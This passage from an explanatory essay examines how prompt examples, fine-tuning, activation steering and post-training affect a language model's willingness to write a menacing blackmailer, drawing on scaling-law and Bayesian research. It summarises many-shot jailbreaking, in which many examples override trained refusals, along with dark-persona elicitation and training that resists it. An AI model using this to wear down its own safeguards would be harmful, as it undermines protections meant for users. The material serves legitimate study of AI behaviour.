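One result is weak evidence that fine-tuning mainly released an ability the models already had. The authors' collected works ranged from about 0.9 million to 10.9 million tokens, and the models trained on more text did no better. If fine-tuning had mainly taught the models something new, extra books might have helped. But even the smallest collection was a lot of text, and perhaps two books are enough to learn a style from.

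The fine-tuned and prompted conditions also differed in ways unrelated to the weights. GPT-4o corrected the grammar and awkward phrasing of the fine-tuned pieces before anyone judged them. More importantly, the fine-tuning data paired every passage with a summary of its contents, so the model repeatedly practised turning a summary into a page of prose. The prompts contained 20 finished excerpts without their summaries, then a new summary to write from, so they gave no example of a summary turned into prose.

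Chakrabarty and colleagues illustrate these summaries with the opening of Annie Ernaux's *Shame*, which shows how much the pairing could matter. In it, the narrator's father tries to kill her mother one Sunday in June. The narrator mentions the cakes she probably brought home from the baker and the comedy programme that was probably on the radio. Afterwards her father, still trembling, keeps asking her, "Why are you crying? I didn't do anything to you." The summary keeps the quarrel, the scream and the scythe, but it leaves out the cakes, the radio and the father's question, and much of what makes the scene frightening is in those details.

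A tester can easily copy this arrangement by putting a short brief before each example passage. Mrs Tarrant's brief might be "a woman lets her lodger know that she has opened his letter". The example then shows how a writer gets from that brief to the ironed shirts, which is the same kind of step the model has to take with Pruett.

There is another way to use an author's text without changing the weights. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, start by running the model over the author's writing. At each point *s* in that text, they compare the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, pₛ, with the token the author actually wrote, eₛ. The difference is the model's error:

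rₛ = eₛ − pₛ

When the model later writes something new, the method adds a correction to its scores for each possible next token:

new scores = old scores + η Σₛ M rₛ

Here η sets the size of the correction, and M estimates how much an error at one point in the author's text should affect the point the model has now reached. The method estimates M by running the model several times with random parts switched off and checking how the scores at the two points vary together.

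Zhang and colleagues tried this on paper titles, news headlines and tweets, and measured how many words the results shared with the real versions. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the average score was 0.271 for examples in the prompt, 0.321 for fine-tuning and 0.335 for the new method. So on these short texts, a model with unchanged weights could do as well as a fine-tuned one when the new method corrected its errors directly. The lower score for prompting therefore doesn't prove that the original model lacked the ability. But the corrections also favour words that the author often uses, so they might be adding some of the style themselves as well as bringing out what the model could already do.

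Chakrabarty and colleagues' contest between writers and models had no zero-shot condition, in which the models would have written the same passages without the 20 excerpts. The excerpts may have improved the writing a great deal and still left it worse than a trained writer's, or they may have done almost nothing.

### Five examples against none

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) included a zero-shot condition. The study used news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 ordinary authors. A model received a summary of a text by one of them, either alone or with five other pieces by the same person, and had to write the text in that person's style.

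Wang and colleagues then used programs to judge the results. One was trained to recognise the authors in each genre, and they counted a success if the right author was among its five most likely matches. Another, GPTZero, estimated whether a person had written the text. The table gives the percentages for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the authors' real writing for comparison.

| Genre | Right author, no examples | Right author, five examples | Right author, real writing | Passed as human, no examples | Passed as human, five examples |
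|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7 | 92.2 | 94.9 | 0.4 | 20.5 |
| Emails | 28.9 | 59.6 | 79.8 | 1.9 | 54.3 |
| Forum posts | 19.1 | 35.6 | 89.7 | 1.2 | 20.8 |
| Blogs | 19.6 | 44.3 | 95.5 | 0.8 | 18.7 |

Five examples roughly doubled the success rate for emails, forum posts and blogs. The rate for news was already high, probably because each journalist covers particular topics and the summary reveals the topic. So passages in the prompt considerably change how a model writes, though the imitation blogs still fell far short of real ones.

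GPT-4o's imitations also became easier to attribute to the right author, but in every genre except emails, under 1 percent of them passed as human. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is especially good at detecting text from GPT models. Even if example passages improve GPT-4o's villain, it may still sound like GPT-4o.

More examples didn't help much. Wang and colleagues varied the number from two to ten and saw little change. Zhang and colleagues tried up to 20 excerpts per author and found that performance peaked at five, though they report this in one sentence without figures. They guess that later excerpts added no new information about style or made the prompt too long for the model to use well. Their models were small and their texts were very short, so five isn't a rule for fiction. A villain may need more examples than a headline if the model has to overcome a trained preference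 for decent characters. Still, it makes sense to choose a few passages carefully before collecting dozens.

### Passages for the blackmailer

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of matching the examples to the target in topic or length. For the other choices, the case for each option is mostly reasoning about what a model could take from the passage.

The choice between violent and restrained passages probably matters most. Suppose the tester chooses this one because it is the nastiest to hand:

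> Kell brought the wrench down on the dashboard and then on the driver's hand. "Where's my money?" he screamed. "You think I'm playing with you? I'll burn your house down!" The driver sobbed. Kell hit him again.

A model that continued the pattern might write:

> Dr Renshaw screamed as Pruett drove the carving knife into the table an inch from her fingers. "You killed him, you drunk!" Pruett shouted. "Two thousand a month, or I'll finish you!"

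After the passages about Mrs Tarrant and the inspector, it might instead write:

> Pruett turned the carving knife round and offered her the handle. "Would you? Mine shake so, these days." She carved. He watched the blade all the way through the joint. "Beautiful," he said. "One would never know."

The first Pruett is much more aggressive. He has a weapon, an insult, a threat and a demand, and a judge who counted hostile acts would score him highly. But he is less dangerous to Dr Renshaw than he was before dinner. He has committed a crime in front of her, so each of them now has something to report to the police. She also knows what he wants and what he will do if he doesn't get it.

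The second Pruett has done nothing she could complain about. She can't tell how much he knows, and she has just carved his dinner because refusing would have looked odd. The violent passage made the villain more aggressive but less menacing, pushing the model further into the crude hostility that Yi and colleagues found in villains written without examples.

Kell's passage makes this likely because almost every sentence in it contains a blow or a shout. Violence is the easiest pattern to continue, just as profanity was what came through most clearly from Tulathimutte. Some violent passages would work better. A man who spreads newspaper on the floor before he hits anyone is frightening because of the newspaper, and Ernaux's father is frightening partly because of the cakes. Any violence in the examples should come from a character who stays in control or a narrator who stays calm. Testing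 violent and restrained sets separately, and scoring aggression separately from menace, would also help, because a mixed set would hide which passages had which effect.

Passages should probably not be too close to the target scene. A passage in which someone blackmails a doctor over dinner shows the model exactly what to do, which helps a writer who needs the scene quickly but makes for a poor test. The model could take the steady hands from the passage as well as the courtesy, so the tester would have to check the new scene for copying. The passage about Mrs Tarrant's laundry is different enough that the model has to work out for itself what a courteous threat to a surgeon would sound like.

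Some evidence suggests that examples close to the target topic can hurt. When Wang and colleagues chose five examples on the same topic as the target instead of five at random, the success rate for recognising the author fell from 69.3 to 36.0 percent for emails and from 43.9 to 22.1 percent for blogs. They suggest that a narrow set of examples shows less of the author's range. The harm may be smaller than it looks, because a separate measure of style, based on features such as word choice and sentence structure, changed by less than three points. Still, the result gives no reason to look for passages about surgeons.

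The closest example to a scene is its own opening. When Wang and colleagues also gave the models up to the first 50 words of the real text, more of the continuations passed as human in all four genres. A tester who writes Pruett's first lines may get a better scene, but the tester will have written part of it.

Using a single author keeps the examples consistent, and Chakrabarty and colleagues had to because their target was that author's style. In a villain test, however, five passages by Shirley Jackson would share her prose style as well as her sense of threat, and the model may pick up the style instead. If the passages come from different authors, menace is one of the few things they share. They should also convey it in different ways, since a model that has seen only Mrs Tarrant and the inspector may have every villain make kindly remarks. A third character could simply wait, and a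 fourth could do the victim a favour that the victim can't refuse.

Dialogue suits the blackmail scene, which is mostly two people talking at a table, and it shows the model how a threat can fit inside an ordinary sentence. But a transcript can't show Dr Renshaw putting down her fork, and without her reaction a polite remark may seem merely polite. Prose narration can show her reaction and also follow the villain's reasoning. Following his reasoning is especially useful for moral divergence, because the role-play experiments found that models had more trouble with a villain's motives than with his manner. A passage in which a swindler calmly works out why his victim ought to be grateful shows the model how a villain justifies himself, which Kell's shouting doesn't. The safest choice is a scene with plenty of talk and a narrator close to the villain. If the narrator explains the threats, though,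 the examples will encourage the habit that the expert readers disliked.

Matching the length of the examples exactly to the length of the target is probably not worth the trouble, because the evidence for it is mixed. When Wang and colleagues did this, the share of forum posts that passed as human rose from 10.9 to 51.5 percent, but the share that matched the right author on the measure of style fell from 71.8 to 56.6 percent. Both shares fell for emails.

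A passage needs to be long enough for the menace to develop. The two short examples about Mrs Tarrant and the inspector show a single remark each, which could teach a model to write one good line but not how to continue the scene. Several hundred words leave room for harmless conversation first, so that the reader can notice when it stops being harmless. At least one or two of the passages should also run to the end of their scenes, with the villain unrepentant. Otherwise the model has no example of how such a scene ends, and may still have Pruett hand over the evidence.

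## How the effect grows with the number of examples

The tester may need more than five passages to get the model to write a cold Pruett. Imitation peaked at five excerpts in one of the style experiments, but with other behaviour that training discourages, the effect of examples can keep growing into the dozens or hundreds.

### Measuring small changes

Counting good scenes is a crude way to track a gradual change. Suppose a model writes a cold Pruett once in 400 attempts with no examples and once in 50 with two examples. The examples have made a cold Pruett eight times as likely, but a tester who asks for twenty scenes with and twenty without them will probably see none in either set.

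Researchers often get round this by supplying a text themselves and measuring how probable the model finds it. The model reads the prompt and then the supplied text, and at each point the researcher records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Take Pruett's line "One would never know", and suppose that each word is one token and that the four probabilities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole line, 0.02. For a full page the product would be absurdly small, so researchers take its logarithm and drop the minus sign:

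negative log-likelihood = −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.9

A lower negative log-likelihood means a more probable text, and zero would mean that the model gave every word a probability of 1. If example passages raised the probability of the line to 0.05, its negative log-likelihood would fall to 3.0.

For many tasks this number falls along a fairly simple curve as the prompt gains examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, write it as

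negative log-likelihood = C n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of examples. K is the level that the curve approaches but never reaches, C is the height above K after one example, and α sets how quickly the curve falls. This is a power law, because n is raised to a fixed power.

With C = 3, α = 0.5 and K = 1, the value is 4 after one example, 2.5 after four, 1.75 after sixteen and about 1.4 after sixty-four. Each time the number of examples quadruples, the gap between the value and K halves. The first few examples therefore lower the value most, but later ones still reduce it. For fiction K would be fairly high, since a model couldn't predict exactly which words a new scene will use, however many passages it was given.

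A steady fall in the negative log-likelihood of a reply can look sudden to someone who only reads the output. A fall from 6 to 4 raises the reply's probability from 0.2 to 1.8 percent, which a reader would probably not notice. A fall from 2 to 0.5 raises it from 14 to 61 percent.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that the effect of examples in bringing out behaviour that training discourages grows with their number according to a power law. The pattern held up to hundreds of examples and in several widely used models. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports similar curves for ordinary, harmless tasks and adds that larger models often need fewer examples.

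The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the general pattern. Arora and colleagues fitted four curves to the results of seven chat models, including a Bayesian one that separates a model's starting preference from its knowledge. Most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. The plain power law also becomes infinite at n = 0, so it can't describe the zero-shot baseline, which matters a good deal for the villain test.

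### Five questionnaires

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful formula for this purpose. The formula includes the baseline and predicts how many examples a model needs before the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default.

The experiments used five personality questionnaires. Three covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain) and narcissism, which psychologists together call the dark triad. The other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire had 1,000 items that asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The answer that fitted the persona was yes for half the items and no for the other half, so a model couldn't score well by agreeing with everything.

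Bigelow and colleagues gave each model prompts containing 0 to 128 items with answers that fitted the persona, followed by a new item. They then measured the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". They tried 25 different numbers of examples and averaged the results over 100 random selections for each. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, with further tests on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. These are all small chat models, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

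The researchers also changed the models' starting preferences directly, by activation steering. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for answers that don't fit a persona from the average for answers that do gives a direction that roughly corresponds to the persona. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs makes the persona more likely, and subtracting it makes the persona less likely. The method doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires access to the activations, so a novelist using a chat website couldn't try it.

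### Deriving the formula

The derivation treats the model's answers as if they came from weighing two hypotheses. Either the prompt calls for the persona, c, or it calls for anything else, c′. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them after the model has read the examples, x:

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first bracket holds the prior odds, which express how strongly the model favours one way of behaving over another before it has seen any examples. The second is the evidence, meaning how much better the persona predicts the examples than the alternative does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

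log odds = log prior odds + log evidence

The log prior odds, b, are negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts. For example, b = −6 means odds of about 1 to 400.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every answer that doesn't fit it. All the answers in the prompt fit the persona, so only the alternative loses log-likelihood, in proportion to the number of examples, N. For an ideal reasoner, twenty examples would therefore provide twice as much evidence as ten.

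Language models get less from each further example. To allow for that, the derivation borrows the power law and lets the nth example contribute A n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The total for N examples is approximately

∫₀ᴺ A n^(−α) dn = [A / (1 − α)] N^(1−α) = g N^(1−α)

where g is short for A / (1 − α). If g is 1.5 and α is 0.5, the first example adds 1.5 to the log odds and the sixteenth adds only about 0.2.

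That leaves steering. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log odds rise in a straight line as the activations move in the persona's direction. If m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit, steering adds a × m however many examples the prompt contains. Putting the three parts together gives

log odds = a m + b + g N^(1−α)

To turn the log odds back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

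Plotted against N^(1−α), this probability forms an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero at first, climbs steeply around the middle and levels off near one. Positive steering moves the whole curve to the left, so the model needs fewer examples, and negative steering moves it to the right.

None of this proves that the models do Bayesian reasoning. The derivation assumes the power law, and Bigelow and colleagues chose a, b, g and α to fit the data. Arora and colleagues, who also start from Bayes' theorem, say they haven't shown that language models are Bayesian learners, because other curves fit just as well. A tester can still use the formula to describe how the effect grows.

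### The crossover point

The crossover point is the number of examples at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default. The log odds are zero there, and solving for N gives

N* = [−(a m + b) / g]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose there is no steering, so m = 0, and that b = −6, g = 1.5 and α = 0.5. Then

N* = (6 / 1.5)² = 4² = 16

If the model starts out more strongly opposed, with b = −9, the answer is

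N* = (9 / 1.5)² = 6² = 36

Starting log odds of −9 are only one and a half times as far from zero as −6, but at α = 0.5 the model needs more than twice as many examples to reach the crossover point. The exponent causes this, and the gap would be much wider at α = 0.75, where the crossover points would be 1,296 and 256. With b = −9 and α = 0.5, steering that added 3 to the log odds could lower the crossover point from 36 to 16.

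The table shows the probability of the demonstrated behaviour in the two cases with α = 0.5.

| Examples | b = −6 | b = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 18% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 82% | 18% |
| 36 | 95% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 95% |

These values are invented, but the formula closely matched the data from the real questionnaires. Bigelow and colleagues repeatedly left out part of the data, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted what was missing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect, and the predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation for crossover points was 0.91.

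The formula was tested on steering strengths left out of the fitting, but it had already been fitted to results for 64 and 128 examples at other strengths. Its success therefore doesn't show that results with five examples can be used to predict results with fifty. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) offers a fairer test of that, using a different formula fitted only to prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. It predicted scores on longer prompts with average errors of 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common-sense reasoning and 0.006 for translation. Unlike writing a blackmail scene, though, those tasks have right answers.

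Bigelow and colleagues also picked questionnaires on which they expected the models to reach nearly 100 percent within 128 examples, so the main experiments would have left out behaviour that never crosses over. The results therefore show how a crossover happens, but not how often to expect one.

The number of examples needed varied a lot across personas and models. In Llama-3.1-8B, narcissism crossed over later than the other personas, perhaps because each narcissistic answer was weaker evidence for the persona. The same could happen with villains. A passage in which a man is merely rude may fit a comedy as well as a thriller, so it may do less to establish what the prompt calls for. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples. Current models are more capable still, so some may cross over early.

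### What a failure at five examples means

If a tester puts five passages in the prompt, asks for twenty scenes and gets a weeping Pruett in all of them, the model may still be able to write a cold one. If the first column of the table described this model, each scene would have a 6.6 percent chance of containing a cold Pruett, and the chance of seeing none in twenty would be about one in four. With b = −9, that chance would be 93 percent. After 36 passages, the same two models would write a cold Pruett in about 19 and 10 of their twenty scenes, respectively.

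A null result with five examples may only mean that five is too few. Testing a series such as 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples makes more sense than spending the same effort on a hundred scenes all written with five. Finding forty good passages is harder than fitting them in the prompt, since at 400 words each they come to about 21,000 tokens, well within the limits of many current models.

The model may also have changed a great deal with little visible effect on its scenes. In the first column, five examples raise the log odds from −6 to about −2.6, more than halfway to the crossover, yet over nine scenes in ten would still be failures. A tester who can read the model's probabilities could detect this change by checking whether a cold version of the scene had become more likely relative to a gentle one. Many commercial models don't provide enough access for this check, so testers can only add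 passages and keep reading the scenes.

Even a long series of passages can't completely rule out a later crossover. If nothing has changed after forty, the model may lack the skill, or the crossover may come at two hundred.

### A yes is not a scene

All these calculations concern a model that answers "Yes" or "No", whereas a model writing Pruett has to keep him convincing through an entire dinner. A model could agree that it would use a secret against somebody and still write a blackmailer who apologises during the meal.

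Research on personality questionnaires gives good reason to worry about this. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, told twelve chat models to adopt particular personalities, then tested their questionnaire answers and their behaviour. Telling the models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how readily they gave in to a user's opinion. Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and barely half of those went in the direction research on people would predict. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that self-reports from 25 models were a poor guide to what they did, even in scenarios written to match the questionnaire statements.

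The mismatch may partly come from the questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that most of this research measures five very broad traits, which don't predict people's behaviour especially well either. It also suggests that a model's answers may sometimes match its behaviour only because the answers are still in the prompt when the model acts.

The best evidence from fiction comes from *ANIMASK*, in which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models take over the characters in 40 stories from a little past halfway. At 3,846 decisions, they compared what a character did with what the same model did after they removed the character's personality, relationships and goals from the prompt. They also interviewed the characters during the story. Average interview marks were high, between 87 and 96 out of 100, but the stories became flatter and cooler than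 the originals. A character achieved a goal at the end in only seven of 240 replays. On about one decision in six, the personality called for pushing harder and the model's default was to hold back. A character's interview marks didn't predict how much its personality affected its choices.

A questionnaire would miss this gap. Pruett might pass the interview, then spend the whole dinner waiting for a better moment. The results were more encouraging when the personality called for crossing a line, for example by threats or deception. With five of the six models, the characters did so about four times in five. Blackmail crosses such a line, so the models might handle the demand for money better than the patient pressure that leads up to it.

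There are other reasons not to apply the numbers to fiction. The questionnaire prompts never told the model to play a psychopath, so the examples had to establish the task as well as overcome the model's preference. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction without examples could raise models' scores for dark traits. A brief that asks for a blackmailer already does some of what the examples had to do, so b should be closer to zero.

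A passage of several hundred words contains far more information than a single "yes" on a questionnaire. In small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues found that longer examples generally had more effect per example. Five passages might therefore have as much effect as fifty questionnaire answers, though most of the information in them might be about setting, period and sentence length.

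The formula has only two outcomes, but a scene can fail by refusal, by softening or by crude aggression, and examples may affect each at a different rate. If refusals disappear after two passages, softening after ten and crude aggression only after thirty, no single crossover point describes the result.

### A likely text can be a bad one

Negative log-likelihood is a closer measure of fiction writing, because it can be computed on a whole scene. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes it as a proxy for how a model will respond. It is a weak proxy for fiction, because it measures the probability the model assigns to a scene someone else wrote, while the tester wants to know how good the model's own scene will be.

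Passages can make a supplied scene more probable simply because it shares their style. If they all use the past tense, British spelling and short paragraphs, a new scene with the same features becomes easier to predict, whether or not anyone in it is frightening. To reduce this problem, the tester could supply two versions of the dinner that differ only in how Pruett behaves, and check whether the passages raise the probability of the cold version more than that of the other.

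Good writing can also be improbable. Few readers would predict the carving knife in the line where Pruett offers Dr Renshaw its handle. A remark about the chill in his voice would be much more predictable, but it would be much worse writing. If a model gives high probability to every word of a scene, the scene may just be full of clichés. Likelihood can show that a change is under way, but someone still has to read what the model writes to judge its quality.

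### When more passages make the scene worse

The formula has the effect of examples rising for ever. In practice, a very long prompt can damage the output.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. As the input grew, performance dropped by 13.9 to 85 percent, even when the models could find all the relevant information and the prompt was well within their limits. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found that adding examples helped at first, but with enough of them, scores fell below those for a prompt with no examples. In *LongWeave* (2025), a test of long-form writing that includes news articles and sales reports, longer inputs also led to worse texts.

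Models can also drift out of character during a long conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of over 100 rounds. The models gradually became less faithful to their characters and more like themselves with no character assigned, although none of the conversations came close to filling the context window. This happened even though each prompt contained, by the end, more than a hundred replies that were meant to be in character. Those replies aren't quite the same as example passages, since the models wrote them and a weak reply becomes a weak example for the next one. Forty passages by good writers may be better at keeping a model in character.

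If a villain improves up to twenty passages and gets worse at forty, the decline may come from the length of the prompt rather than a limit on the model's skill. The tester can check by replacing the forty passages with others of the same length and quality in which nobody is dangerous, such as scenes from a picnic or a house move, and asking for a scene about a decent character. If that scene is also worse than one written with a short prompt, length is probably the cause.

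### Training that weakens the effect

Developers can also train a model to resist examples. Anthropic reported in 2024 that such fine-tuning only delayed the effect, but a year later Ackerman and Panickssery used it to greatly reduce how much additional examples increased harmful answers and insults from Llama-3.1-8B. The model still learned an unrelated number task from examples as well as before. If such training carried over to fiction, a model could keep writing a weeping Pruett after any number of passages, even though it still had the skill to write a cold one. Testing it with harmless examples would not reveal the problem, because it would perform normally on them.

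## Reading the curve: lowered readiness or lost knowledge

Suppose cold Pruetts become more common as the tester adds passages, but only slowly, or only up to a point. Post-training could have caused this by making the model less ready to treat the task as one that calls for a cold villain, or by damaging its knowledge of how to write one. Arora and colleagues designed their Bayesian scaling law partly to tell these two causes apart.

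### The law

In the law, a task is a possible source of the examples. Here there are two tasks, one that produces cold villains and one that produces gentle ones. Each task has a prior probability, ρ, and assigns a probability to every possible example. These per-example probabilities represent the model's knowledge of the task, since a model with good knowledge of cold villains can predict what one will do next.

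As the model reads the examples, Bayes' theorem updates the probabilities of the tasks. The updated probability of a task is its posterior. The model then predicts the next example by averaging the tasks' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. With two tasks, this gives

p = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

where p is the probability of another example of the demonstrated kind after n examples. The priors of the demonstrated task and its rival are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, which add up to 1. P⁺ is the probability that the demonstrated task gives to its own examples, and P⁻ is the probability that the rival gives to those same examples. K, the efficiency coefficient, is the amount of evidence the model takes from each example. At K = 1 each example counts as one full update, and at K = 0.5 it takes two.

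Suppose that P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.2, K = 1 and the cold task has a prior of 0.01. With no examples,

p = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.21

Each cold example is four times as probable under the cold task as under the gentle one, so five of them multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. Odds of 1 to 99 become odds of about 10 to 1, which is a posterior of 0.91, and

p = 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.2 ≈ 0.75

The table compares this model with two that post-training has changed. One has a lower prior, 0.0001, and the other has a lower P⁺, 0.4.

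| Examples | Original model | Less ready (prior 0.0001) | Less knowledge (P⁺ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The less ready model needs more examples but eventually matches the original, so its curve shifts to the right. The model with less knowledge never gets past 0.4, however many examples it is given, so its curve has a lower ceiling.

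At five examples, though, the two changed models are almost identical, so a tester who tried only five passages could not tell them apart. Halving P⁺ also makes each example weaker evidence, because a cold example is now only twice as probable under the cold task as under the gentle one. The curve therefore rises late as well as stopping early.

A late rise can also come from a low K. If K fell to 0.5 in the original model, the model would need ten examples to reach 0.75, but the ceiling would still be 0.8. The ceiling is therefore the better guide to lost knowledge. Bigelow and colleagues' crossover formula can't show a lower ceiling, because it assumes that a model that has fully adopted a persona always gives the matching answer, so every curve ends at 1.

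Arora and colleagues' law also relies on the strong assumption that all the examples are identical. Five villains by five different writers are far from identical.

### Why preference training might change only the prior

There is a theoretical reason to expect a shift. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard result for preference training with a reward model. If the training worked perfectly, the new probability of each response would be proportional to

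old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose every gentle scene earns one point more than every cold scene, and β is 4.6. The odds against a cold scene then grow by a factor of e^4.6, or about 100, which is roughly the drop from a prior of 0.01 to 0.0001.

If all the cold scenes earn the same reward, their relative probabilities don't change. The model is less ready to write any of them, but the best cold Pruett is still as likely as before compared with the worst one. Real training adjusts weights that serve many purposes, however, so it may also change these relative probabilities.

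### Small models with a known ability

It is hard to show that a commercial model has lost an ability, because outsiders rarely know what it could do before. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial text. Five hidden Markov models, random processes that emit symbols according to a hidden state that changes at random, produced the text in equal amounts. The small models had learned all five processes, so the researchers knew the abilities existed before trying to suppress four of them. The fitted priors for the five processes were also roughly equal, as expected from the equal mix.

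Fine-tuning on text from a single process then shifted the priors abruptly towards that process. Small amounts of this training had little effect on the models' knowledge of the other four processes, but larger amounts reduced that knowledge too. The priors of larger models took more training to shift.

Direct preference optimization, with one process preferred and the others rejected, did more damage. It changed the per-example probabilities of every process and lowered even those of the preferred one. Every curve tested, including the Bayesian one, fitted worse as this training went on. This matters here because OLMo's villains became less faithful after the same kind of training. A lower prior could explain that drop, but these experiments give no reason to assume it does.

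In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a more reassuring pattern in other small models. Their models predicted sequences that usually followed a simple rule but sometimes needed a more complicated one. After further training, the models were slow to use the complicated rule. The choice of training data had changed the models' prior, and the training objective had changed how sharply they committed to their predictions. The lost response was still detectable and largely recoverable.

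### Llama before and after instruction training

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, called Base and Instruct. They put as many examples in the prompt as would fit and recorded the probability of each successive answer. Three of the tests were questionnaires on the dark triad, and another used harmful requests followed by compliant answers.

The Instruct model had lower priors on the unwanted behaviour than the Base model, but with enough examples its posterior still rose close to 1. Arora and colleagues concluded that instruction training had changed the model's readiness but not its knowledge.

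The fitted values in the paper's appendix are less clear-cut. Each questionnaire has two ceilings, one for answers that show the trait and one for answers that don't.

| Test | Ceiling, Base | Ceiling, Instruct | K, Base | K, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
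| Psychopathy | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.155 | 0.064 |

On harmful requests, the ceiling fell by more than half, which under the law means lost knowledge. A posterior close to 1 doesn't rule out lost knowledge, since in the invented example with P⁺ = 0.4, the model becomes certain of the task and still gives the demonstrated answer only 40 percent of the time.

Llama had not necessarily lost the ability to comply, however. Arora and colleagues measured compliance by the probability of the fixed opening "Here is how", and a chat model may be more likely to begin a compliant answer some other way. The law also fitted this test much less closely than it fitted the questionnaires.

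On the questionnaires, the ceiling was higher after instruction training. Base levelled off at around 0.6, not much better than guessing between yes and no, while Instruct eventually matched the persona almost every time. Instruct's lower K means it needed more examples to get there. This doesn't look like lost knowledge, but the prior isn't the only thing that changed.

### How literally to take the numbers

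Across seven chat models, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.1628, measured as a share of the average probability observed, against 0.1599 for a logistic curve, an S-shape with no tasks or priors. In the small artificial models, the Bayesian law did best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5 percent, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. Given the first 10 percent, the power law was slightly better. So ρ, P⁺ and K are only one interpretation of the curve.

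Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning is Bayesian. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) argues from theory that it is, and some experiments on simple tasks support this. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models the results of biased coin flips. The models often started with the wrong expectation but then updated it broadly as Bayes' theorem requires. The flips also outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. If fiction works the same way, example passages with shouting villains could outweigh an instruction to keep Pruett courteous.

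One objection is that language models may not update their predictions as a Bayesian reasoner should. If a Bayesian reasoner expects further examples to raise its prediction on average, it should raise the prediction now. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which modern language models broke this rule.

Another objection is that the order of interchangeable examples affects language models but shouldn't matter to a Bayesian reasoner. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept this in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* and measure how much it worsens the models' predictions. They gave two Qwen models 256 random symbols and compared the models' lightly smoothed predictions of the next symbol with the exact Bayesian answer. The models lost 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction (the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit). Their predictions were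 closer to the Bayesian answer than to simple counting, especially after only a few symbols.

The result looks worse when models have to work out probabilities explicitly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with Twenty Questions and an invented protein-classification problem. Without reasoning, the models' beliefs soon departed from Bayes' theorem, but reasoning closed most of the gap. Judging hypotheses on request differs from continuing a pattern, so this is only indirect evidence about writing villains, but it is a good reason to keep the reasoning setting the same throughout a test.

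These results support using the law as an approximate description of average behaviour, but they give little reason to trust a value fitted to one set of passages in one order. Bigelow and colleagues' formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual results.

### Evidence that doesn't need the law

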